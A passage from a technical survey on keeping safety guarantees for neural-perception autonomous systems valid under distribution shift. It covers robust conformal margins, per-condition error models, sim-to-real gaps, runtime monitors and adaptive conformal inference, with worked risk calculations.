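This is ordinary conformal prediction with the accepted risk lowered from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\varepsilon$ to offset the additive loss. With 99 calibration runs, an $\alpha$ of 10% and a radius $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, there is no finite margin, so a target risk of 1 in 100,000 requires a radius below 0.00001.

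*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to predict during operation whether a run will meet its requirement. The requirement is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements such as "the altitude stays at or above 60 feet for the next 105 time steps". Each run has a score, and a positive score means the run meets the requirement. In the altitude example, the score is the lowest altitude in the run minus 60 feet. The monitor predicts the rest of the run, computes the predicted score and subtracts a margin for prediction errors. If the result is still positive, the run meets the requirement with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

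Suppose the predicted lowest altitude is 68 feet. The monitor can give its assurance with a margin of 6 feet, but not with a robust margin of 9 feet.

Their running example is a simulated F-16 with random noise added to its altitude at every time step. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration runs and 3.5 feet in deployment, and the target is 80%. The effect on the altitude at a single moment is easy to calculate:

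| Margin for the altitude at one moment | Size | Coverage in calibration | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8 feet | 80% | 73% |
| Robust, with radius 0.074 | 4.6 feet | 87% | 81% |

The radius of 0.074 is the exact distance between the two noise distributions. The ordinary margin loses 7.2 percentage points of coverage here, only 0.2 points less than the additive bound of 7.4.

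The result is much worse for whole runs. Over 106 time steps with independent noise, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.47, which leaves no finite margin at an accepted risk of 20%. Zhao and colleagues state their assumption for whole runs, then use the fact that the distance between scores cannot be larger than the distance between runs. In an example like this one, an engineer would do better to bound the distance between scores directly.

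### Generating calibration data for the present conditions

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the radius small by generating calibration data that match current conditions. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment varies. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data, on how large prediction errors tend to be for each value of that quantity. During operation, the car measures the quantity, generates several hundred errors for that value and computes a margin from them. These are errors in predicting where other vehicles will move, but the method could also use errors in reading camera images.

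The generated errors will not match the real ones exactly, so the margin still needs widening. One of the formulas that Rahaman and colleagues describe allows every error to grow by up to $\varepsilon$ metres and a share $\rho$ of the errors to change by any amount. For a large calibration set, the robust margin is approximately

$$q_{1-\alpha+\rho} + \varepsilon$$

where $q_{1-\alpha+\rho}$ is the margin with coverage $1-\alpha+\rho$. With an accepted risk of 10%, a share of 2% and a growth of 0.3 metres, the engineer takes the margin that covers 92% of the generated errors and adds 0.3 metres.

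A limit in metres on how much errors can grow has an advantage for rare failures. If no error grows by more than 0.3 metres, adding 0.3 metres to the error bound preserves the guarantee at any probability level, including 1 in 100,000. But the limit has to hold for even the worst errors, and it doesn't hold if the network misses a pedestrian it would have detected in summer.

The experiments simulate a car in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. Ten test environments differ from the calibration environment in the agents' speeds and sideways movement. Rahaman and colleagues trained the diffusion model on every other environment and tested it on all ten, with a target of 90%. The car could tell the environments apart by briefly measuring the other agents' average sideways speed.

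The experiments compared four kinds of margin. When the car planned its whole route at the start, margins from the single calibration environment led to frequent safety violations, and margins from generated data without widening also led to violations. The two kinds of widened margin kept the car almost perfectly safe and met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions when the car used the other two margins, even where their coverage was poor, so the collision rate alone would have understated the problem.

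Four of the five environments absent from the training data lie between two that were in it, so the test provides little evidence about conditions outside the range of that data. The theory behind one of the widened margins also has a gap, because the margin requires a limit on the largest change in the errors, but its radius comes from a theorem that limits only the root-mean-square change. If 1% of the errors grew by 1 metre and the rest stayed the same, the root-mean-square change would be 0.1 metres, but the largest would be 1 metre.

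The method may also be too slow for the simulated car, which receives a new command every 125 milliseconds. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed under 500 milliseconds when the method generated 500 to 1,000 errors. A total close to 500 milliseconds would be too slow.

### One error table per condition

Model checking can handle changes in weather or lighting by using a different confusion matrix for each condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones.

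They built a Markov chain for each condition and summarised 20 steps of it in two parts. The vector $b$ gives the probability of failing from each starting state, and the matrix $A$ gives the probability of surviving and ending in each other state. For one stretch of taxiway followed by another, the failure probabilities are

$$b_{1,2} = b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

because the plane either fails on the first stretch or survives it and fails on the next. Once the program has a summary for each condition, it can combine them in any order with little extra computation.

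The table gives the highest risk of failure over 40 steps for a plane that starts on the centre line and heading straight with probability at least 90%.

| Lighting | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One confusion matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. It is right only if the lighting on the taxiway changes at random at every step, in the same proportions as in the data set.

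If nobody knows the order of the conditions, a further rule still gives a bound. It requires a set of starting distributions from which a stretch in any condition fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and returns the surviving planes to the same set. Then $k$ stretches in any order fail with probability at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

Watson and colleagues proved this with $\varepsilon = 0.306$ for bright and dark stretches in any order, which gives a bound of 84% over five stretches. They proved it with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for bright stretches alone, which lowers the bound to 4.9%. The two proofs use different starting distributions, but the comparison strongly supports restricting this system to bright light. Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute figures with caution because the models are highly simplified.

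The method assumes that an expert can list all the conditions and supply a data set for each one. For a condition without a table, it gives no bound. An engineer could borrow the table of a similar condition, but dusk is not necessarily a compromise between day and night. In Li and colleagues' landing study, glare from a low sun defeated the network in nearly normal light. The alternative is to assume the worst. If a share $u$ of runs take place in conditions without a table, and the risk in all other runs is at most $\beta$, then

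$$\text{system risk} \le (1-u)\,\beta + u$$

Unlisted conditions cause the same additive loss. To keep the braking car's risk near 1 in 100,000, they would have to occur in far fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches, or the car would have to recognise them and stop in time. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) therefore stress in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that the data behind a confusion matrix must accurately reflect the operating conditions.

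### An idealised sensor and a real one

A data set can also fail to represent the real environment because it comes from a simulator. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to drive around a square track. In an earlier study, a team that included two of these researchers had trained neural network controllers for the car in simulation and proved them safe there. On a real track of similar shape, the car crashed repeatedly. Metallic surfaces deflected some of the laser pulses, so the lidar scans showed gaps where there were walls. When the researchers covered those surfaces, the car crashed much less often.

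Waite and colleagues tried to close the gap by learning the sensor's faults from 115 real runs. They trained a classifier to predict which of the 21 beams in a scan would be deflected and set those beams to the maximum range. They then simulated the four controllers again with the more realistic scans.

| Controller | Idealised lidar | Safe runs with learned faults | Safe runs on the real track |
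|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved safe | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | Proved safe | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | Proved safe | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | Proved safe | 29% | 0% |

These figures put a lower limit on the distance between the simulated and real distributions of runs. Crashes had probability zero in the idealised model, so the lower limit is about 0.1 for controllers 2 and 3, 0.2 for controller 1 and close to 1 for controller 4. No robust margin could have covered the distance for controller 4. A team that looked only at the simulation would have had no reason to treat that controller differently from the others.

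The learned faults removed most of the discrepancy, but the model still overestimated safety for all four controllers. It was trained on all 115 runs, so none were left to test its scans independently. Its scans had nearly the same average effect on steering as the real scans, but in some cases the steering commands differed by the full range of 30 degrees. Larger classifiers reproduced the training scans more accurately but did not consistently predict crash rates better.

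Waite and colleagues then added a network that removes the faults from a scan, and proved that the car with controller 2 takes a right-hand turn safely under the learned model. They left testing this version on a real car to future work. The proof still depends on a sensor model, though a better one than before.

### The dispute over the radius

The defence of robust methods starts from the fact that an ordinary guarantee assumes a radius of zero. Assuming a positive radius is more cautious, and stating it gives others something to check. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that engineers often don't know the radius exactly, and treat it as a setting for adding robustness, as control engineers have long done with uncertain models of machines.

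An engineer can also report how much shift a margin tolerates. With 999 calibration runs, the 990th smallest error covers 99% of new runs when there is no shift, so using it as the margin keeps the risk within 10% for any shift up to 0.09. This holds wherever the car drives. Whether the shift in a particular place is smaller than 0.09 remains an open question, but people can argue about it with evidence.

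Critics reply that evidence is missing where it matters. Rahaman and colleagues concede that the radius cannot be determined without prior knowledge. For conditions without data, they propose estimating it from the most similar conditions they have seen, which assumes that similar conditions produce similar errors. Barber and colleagues say their own bound is meaningless if the distance is very large.

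Testing a radius also requires many labelled cases from the new environment. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of errors beyond a margin takes several thousand. A team with those cases could calibrate on them directly and would not need a radius.

A team can use shifts measured in past environments, rather than a guess, to bound the shift in a new one. Suppose the team has measured the shift from its original data in each of 19 cities, and the next city is exchangeable with those 19. By the usual ranking argument, there is a 95% probability that the next city's shift will be no larger than the largest of the 19. The remaining 5% is a risk that the guarantee fails, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take 99,999 cities.

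Rahaman and colleagues warn that overly large radii also make the controller too conservative, and that at the limit the margin becomes infinite and the car cannot move. Even moderate caution slows a system down. In Beirami and Islam's simulated F-16, the conformal safeguard increased the time to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds in normal conditions. With a simple limit on how fast the throttle could move, the aircraft settled in 4.7 seconds. Under strong disturbances, it met the speed requirement in 15 of 20 runs with the throttle limit and 19 of 20 with the conformal safeguard, a difference that could be due to chance.

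The defenders have the better case when physics limits the shift, as with a sensor whose maximum noise is known, or when the accepted risk is around 10% and the plausible shifts are smaller than that. For weather that nobody has recorded, the critics are right that the radius is a guess. If the accepted risk is 1 in 100,000, a radius in total variation distance would have to be accurate to five decimal places.

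### Deliberate attacks

An attacker chooses which errors occur, so a measured error rate is a poor predictor of how often they will occur. An error that affects one image in a million by accident could affect every image that an attacker prepares. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues treat a drone that deliberately departs from its swarm's plan as another distribution shift, but the radius then has to cover every shift the attacker can cause. The additive bound applies with a distance of 0.01 if attacks can occur in at most 1% of runs, but if they can occur in any run, the distance may be 1 and the bound then guarantees nothing.

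Worst-case methods are a better fit for attacks because they don't depend on how often an error occurs. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) assume a limit on how much an attacker can alter the input, compute the largest estimation error this could cause, and check that the loop stays safe for every error up to that size. They demonstrated the error calculation only on small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the safety check on a separate example. A limit on changes to the image may also not cover an attacker who alters the scene itself. A perception contract protects against any attack that keeps the estimates inside the permitted set, but conformance measured on ordinary images is no evidence that an attacker can't push them outside it.

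## Checking in deployment whether the error model still holds

A guarantee doesn't have to survive every shift if somebody notices in time that it has failed. A car whose network is unreliable in fog can still be safe if it detects the fog and stops. Engineers then need a reliable way to detect the shift rather than a limit on its size. They can check the error model before deployment, using labelled data from the new environment, or the car can check it while driving, usually without labels.

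### Testing the old model on new data

Before deployment, Peper and colleagues use labelled data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the perception error rates there lie within the intervals of the old interval Markov decision process.

The calculation is Bayesian. For each state, it starts by treating all combinations of error rates as equally likely. If the $K$ possible estimates then occur $n_1, \ldots, n_K$ times in the new data, the updated belief about the rates $p$ is a Dirichlet distribution, and the confidence for that state is

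$$1-\gamma_s = \Pr(p \in \Delta_s), \qquad p \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1+n_1, \ldots, 1+n_K)$$

Here $\Delta_s$ contains every combination of rates that fits the old intervals. A program estimates the probability by drawing many combinations from the distribution and calculating the share that fit.

For the braking car, 50 misses in 500 frames gave an interval of 7.5% to 13.0% for the miss rate. If the team finds 20 misses in 200 frames in a new city, it can be about 80% confident that the new miss rate lies in that interval. With 40 misses in 200 frames, the confidence falls below 1%. Low confidence doesn't always indicate a shift, because it can also result from having too few frames. The 20 misses in 200 frames match the old observed rate of 10% exactly, and at the same rate, 200 misses in 2,000 frames would raise the confidence above 99%.

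Peper and colleagues tested the method on their simulated vehicle that steers towards a waypoint, with 1,000 runs in each environment. To create a shift, they added a constant error to the vehicle's estimates of the waypoint's position. Confidence was zero in all ten shifted environments, five of which appear here.

| Size of the added error | Successful runs | Confidence in the old model |
|---|---|---|
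| None (four trials) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.50 | 40.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 2.80 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but ten trial runs would almost certainly have exposed any of these shifts, because at a success rate of 50.5% the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the range that the old model allowed, which began at 58%. They could not label environments with smaller shifts and left them out. A check would be most useful in those environments, because a fall in the success rate from 100% to 80% is much harder to notice.

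The confidence figures are also medians over states, but the theorem behind the safety bound assumes that the error rates in every state lie inside their intervals. If a vehicle passes through 20 states with a median confidence of 0.78, at least ten of them have a confidence of 0.78 or less. If the error rates are independent across states, the probability that all of them lie inside their intervals is at most $0.78^{10}$, or 8%. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median is a sensible score for sorting environments, but it is not the probability that the guarantee holds.

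Even if 0.78 is correct, it is a weak assurance. If the braking car's risk is at most 1 in 100,000 when the model applies, and there is a 22% chance that it doesn't, the overall bound on the risk is about 22%. Simply counting successes gives a much stronger result in the waypoint test, where all 1,000 runs succeeded in each unshifted trial. This shows a success rate of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence. The Bayesian check would be more useful where engineers can collect labelled images but can't safely let the machine drive itself.

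The computed safety bound depends heavily on the size of the square tiles into which the engineer divides the vehicle's surroundings:

| Tile width | Lower bound on safety | Confidence in the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.41 |

Making the tiles 6% narrower, from 0.8 to 0.75, raises the bound tenfold for the same vehicle. All four bounds can be true, since each is only a lower limit and the vehicle succeeded in every run. But the last row does not match another table in the same paper. With the same tile width and 95% confidence level for the intervals, that table gives a bound of 69% from the starting corner and at most 84% from any of ten starting points. The paper does not explain the difference.

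The waypoint test also uses no camera, because the estimation errors are random numbers. A second case study uses a neural network that reads a simulated car's position from images as the car climbs a hill. The bounds there reach 99.9%, but this is for starting states only a few steps from the goal. The comparison with shifted environments covers only the waypoint test.

### What a vehicle can check without the truth

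Conditions can change after a team has approved an environment. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether a premise of the guarantee still appears to hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, explain the basic difficulty using an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. One premise of its safety proof is that the estimated distance to an obstacle is close to the true distance:

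$$|D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{estimated}}| \le \varepsilon$$

The vehicle has only the estimate, so a monitor must rely on indirect signs, which Ferreira and colleagues survey. A monitor can examine the image for noise or water droplets, compare the network's internal activity with activity recorded in training, or check whether a detected object disappears and reappears across successive frames. It can also compare the camera's result with a lidar scan or a second camera.

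The laws of motion provide another check. When the braking car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, the distance should fall by two metres per frame, so a sudden jump of ten metres reveals an error. Persistent errors are harder to catch. An estimate that is always five metres too long also falls by two metres per frame, and if the network misses an obstacle in every frame, there is no sudden change to detect. An inverse perception contract has a similar limitation, since it gives a range of possible true states but doesn't indicate when the true state is outside that range.

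A premise may also matter only in some situations. An error in the underwater vehicle's distance estimate can cause a collision only if the vehicle has detected an obstacle. Otherwise, the danger is that it has missed one. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose giving each premise its own monitor and combining the results with a logical formula.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, using simulations of an underwater vehicle and a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. For the underwater vehicle, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state covered by the safety proof. The other checked whether the last four observations fitted the models of the vehicle's motion and sensors. Each monitor reported the probability that its assumption held, and the simplest way to combine these probabilities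 was to multiply them. In about a third of runs a fin got stuck, which violated the second assumption.

The combined monitor gave a safe case a higher probability than an unsafe one 82% of the time for the underwater vehicle and 78% for the car, where guessing would give 50%. The reported probabilities were off by an average of 11 and 13 percentage points, respectively. At the level where they were most overconfident, they exceeded the true chance of safety by about 18 points in both studies. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make the monitors more cautious, but for the car, one monitor's readings above 90% became less cautious. They suggest treating such a monitor as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

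A system can stay safe even when a premise fails. When the premises failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time. These shares are low because the researchers chose premises closely tied to safety. By contrast, a perfect monitor of the perception contract would probably have raised an alarm on nearly all of the 30 safe simulated aircraft landings.

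### Missed and false alarms in the risk sum

A monitor's errors add to the system risk. Let $u$ be the probability that the premises fail in a run, and $m$ the probability that the monitor then gives no alarm, or gives it too late. Let $f$ be the probability of a false alarm when the premises hold. After an alarm the car switches to a fallback, such as stopping, which fails with probability at most $r$. If the risk is at most $\beta$ when the premises hold, then

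$$\text{system risk} \le \beta + f r + u(m + r)$$

The term $fr$ covers fallbacks that fail after a false alarm. The last term counts every missed alarm as a safety failure, because the guarantee no longer applies.

Take the braking car with fog in 1% of runs, a monitor that misses 10% of foggy runs and raises false alarms in 5% of clear ones, and a fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses. The bound is

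$$1 + 5 + 100 + 1 = 107 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

Without the monitor, the bound would be about 1,001 in 100,000. The monitor lowers it by almost 90%, but missed alarms still contribute 100 times the original risk. Reducing that contribution to 1 in 100,000 would require a miss rate of 0.1%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,000 independent foggy runs without a missed alarm, and it can't collect runs in conditions nobody has anticipated.

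At 80 encounters an hour, a 5% false-alarm rate would also cause about four needless stops an hour. About 85% of all alarms would be false because clear runs are so much more common than foggy ones, and a human supervisor might learn to ignore the alarms.

Published error rates for monitors often come from small samples. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the FAME monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the system itself had not signalled, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With samples this small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 21%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. The paper attributes the two missed failures to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but they count in the risk sum whatever their cause.

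A monitor's threshold can also fail to carry over to new data. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots controlled by large neural networks. One monitor's threshold was chosen to give 5% false alarms on validation data, but its false alarm rate averaged 26.5% in the evaluation. In the example above, that rate would raise the contribution of false alarms from 5 to about 27 in 100,000. *RESCUE* also reports that a good score for telling failures from successes can be misleading. All 262 failed runs in its data reached the 220-step limit, so run length alone was a strong clue to failure. Correcting for length lowered one monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

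An alarm must also leave enough time to act. If a monitor needs ten frames to reach a decision, the braking car travels 20 metres in the meantime. In one group of tests in *RESCUE*, an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. In one of those tests, a trained monitor's alarms were timed no better than random ones. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a bound by Kaczmarek that includes the monitor's delay, missed alarms and false alarms. It also points out that such bounds assume the monitor's errors are random and have measurable rates, and that an attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs can make this assumption false.

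The fallback may be the weakest part. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 failures, and in every one the fallback had started but was not sufficient. Only nine also involved a late or missing detection. Ferreira and colleagues note that designers struggle to build a simple controller that can drive safely without neural perception. The usual alternatives are emergency braking and handing control to a human, as the TaxiNet guard does. Braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and the handover may be too slow. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the safeguard and its fallback. In that case, $r$ is high when the car needs the fallback.

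### Limits of recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. Total variation distance limits how well any of them can work. Whatever rule a monitor uses, it raises an alarm for some set of inputs. The probability of that set is $f$ under the old distribution and $1-m$ under the new one, and these can differ by at most the distance $d$. Therefore

$$1-m \le f+d$$

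In the simulated F-16 with noisy altitude, the distance between the old and new noise was 0.074. A monitor that uses a single altitude reading and has a 5% false-alarm rate can detect this shift at most 12.4% of the time. Evidence builds up over a run, but the aircraft may need the warning before there is enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

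Foggy and clear images hardly overlap, so this limit does not prevent a monitor from detecting fog. A practical monitor can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise two popular approaches. One treats a network's uncertainty as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But a network's output can be uncertain for a familiar kind of image, such as a distant pedestrian at dusk, and highly confident for an object absent from its training data. The other approach measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, but a large distance does not reliably indicate an unfamiliar input either. They argue that these errors are irreducible, and that larger models and more data do not solve the problem.

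Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a network can fail on some familiar images and handle some unfamiliar ones correctly, and they recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs. They also report conflicting results in the literature, including a comparison in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

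A monitor that uses only the detector's internal signals may fail in the same cases as the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a separate, general-purpose vision model to help predict when a detector has missed a person. The second model can catch failures in which the detector's own signals look normal. It may also make its own mistakes, so a team would have to measure how often the two models fail together.

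### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference makes no attempt to decide whether conditions have changed. It widens the margin after an error that exceeds it and narrows the margin after one that doesn't. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the margin at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each failure lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one step in ten fails.

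The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so the next step cannot fail and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the rule reports an empty range, so the next step must fail. Hence $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}$$

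Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ is bounded, the difference shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Gibbs and Candès state the result as

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta T}$$

With a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.091, so the stated bound allows an error rate of up to 19.1% against a target of 10%. The proof gives a tighter limit in the dangerous direction, where the error rate exceeds the target. Because $\alpha_{T+1}$ can't fall below $-\eta$, the excess is at most $(\alpha_1+\eta)/(\eta T)$, or 0.011, so the error rate can't exceed 11.1%. The 0.091 figure is needed only for error rates below the target.

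Neither limit guarantees that the margin will hold at any particular moment. The margin could hold for 900 steps and then fail for 100 in a row, which is ten seconds at ten frames per second, and the average failure rate would still be exactly 10%. The rule can also shrink the margin just before a larger one is needed. After 100 easy frames on an empty motorway, $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the car enters the next town with a margin meant to cover only 80% of errors.

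The rule becomes impractical when the target failure rate is very low. With a target of 1 in 100,000 and the same step size, one failure pushes $\alpha_t$ about 0.01 below zero, and each success then raises it by only one ten-millionth. The margin would stay infinite for about 100,000 frames, or nearly three hours, and the car would have no safe plan during that time.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days with a target of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed conformal margins failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive margins kept coverage close to the target. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the step size over time and gives guarantees over shorter windows, though still not for a single moment.

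Share prices suit the method because the true value arrives within a day, and the rule requires finding out promptly whether each error exceeded the margin. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check its prediction one second later, if its sensors locate the pedestrian accurately. If the car's estimate of its current distance to an obstacle is wrong, though, it may never get the true distance unless a more accurate sensor measures it.

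*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated robot and a simulated quadrotor that must avoid an obstacle while random disturbances push them off course. The controller plans ten steps ahead. Because its predictions for those steps can't be checked yet, it compares the latest outcome with predictions it made earlier.

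With adaptive margins, the robot and the quadrotor reached their goals safely in all 100 runs for each kind of disturbance. With a controller that ignored the disturbances, the robot never succeeded and the quadrotor succeeded in 40% to 45% of runs. Zhou and colleagues also let the margin differ between the two directions of error, which allowed both machines to pass closer to the obstacle without hitting it.

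The disturbances affected motion rather than perception, so the simulation could supply the true outcome after every step. The overall mix of noise also never changed, even in the condition described as time-varying, where the simulation chose at random between the same two kinds of noise at every step. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the adaptive margins with fixed conformal ones, which might have worked equally well.

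## How much a guarantee is worth when its model may be wrong

Even after validation and monitoring, a team can't be certain that its error model is right. It may have proved that the risk is tiny if the model holds, but a decision to deploy also has to allow for the chance that it doesn't. If $u$ is the probability that the model is wrong, $\beta$ the risk when it is right and $r$ the risk when it is wrong, the law of total probability gives an overall risk of

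$$R = (1-u)\,\beta + u\,r$$

Suppose a team has proved a risk of 1 in a million per run. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that 10% of runs would then end in an accident. The overall risk is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001$$

or 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the proved figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better proof hardly helps. Lowering the proved risk to 1 in a billion would reduce the overall risk by only 0.1%.

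The formula looks like the earlier one for runs in unlisted conditions, but $u$ is now a degree of belief about one model instead of a share of runs. Because that model is right or wrong for the whole fleet, the accident rate will be either one in a million runs or one in ten. The team doesn't yet know which of these it will be, but it will not be one in 1,000.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make the general argument about catastrophic risks, such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over 1 in a million.

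### Putting a number on the doubt

A 1% chance that a model is wrong is hard to interpret, because nobody can draw models at random and count the bad ones. Ord and colleagues accept that this chance can't be estimated accurately, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change how people interpret a very small risk. They base their estimates on records of past mistakes. One statistical analysis suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose.

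*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates by comparison with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, there is no alternative to imprecise and contested expert judgements.

The closest thing perception models have to a track record is a set of comparisons with real machines or detailed simulations. All four of Waite and colleagues' racing controllers were proved safe under idealised lidar, but each crashed at least some of the time on the real track. In Cleaveland and colleagues' braking test, the models with point estimates never gave the right probability of safety. These researchers were looking for such gaps, so their results don't show how often guarantees fail. But they suggest that 1% is optimistic for a model nobody has compared with the real system.

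The estimate also depends on what counts as wrong. No error model is exactly true, so Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate for its purpose. For a safety bound, an adequate model is one for which the true risk is no higher than $\beta$. They split the probability that an argument is sound into three factors:

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculation})$$

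For a perception guarantee, the theory includes the theorems about Markov chains or exchangeable cases, and the model includes the error table and the dynamics. Suppose a team judges the three factors to be correct with probabilities of 99.9%, 95% and 99%. The argument is then sound with probability of about 94%, and most of the doubt comes from the model. Checking the proof by computer would not reduce that doubt about the model.

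A team that doesn't want to estimate the probability that its model is wrong can start with an acceptable risk and solve for that probability. Ord and colleagues use this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of a flawed safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. For a car with a target accident rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% accident rate under a wrong model, the chance of a wrong model would have to be below 1 in 10,000. Critics can then ask what evidence supports that. Peper and colleagues' confidence of 0.65 to 0.78 in their unshifted environments is far below the 0.9999 required.

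A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But a model-checking result and a conformal margin that use the same summer images could both fail in winter, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

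### Models that are wrong in a harmless direction

A wrong model can also overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues concede that this objection would defeat their argument when the estimated risk is moderate. When the estimate is very small, though, nearly every other possible value is higher. In the example with a proved risk of 1 in a million, suppose the car would be perfectly safe in half of the cases where the model is wrong. This would halve the second term, but the overall risk would still be about 1 in 2,000. If the proved risk held in those cases instead, the overall risk would be higher by less than 1 in a million.

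In one of their cases, the argument was flawed but its conclusion held. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on planets that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis gave a risk below 1 in a trillion.

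This happens with perception guarantees too, because many of them are deliberately pessimistic. In Li and colleagues' simulated landings, about 14 estimates per flight broke the contract, but all 30 flights were safe. A team should therefore count only the premise failures that would push the true risk above $\beta$.

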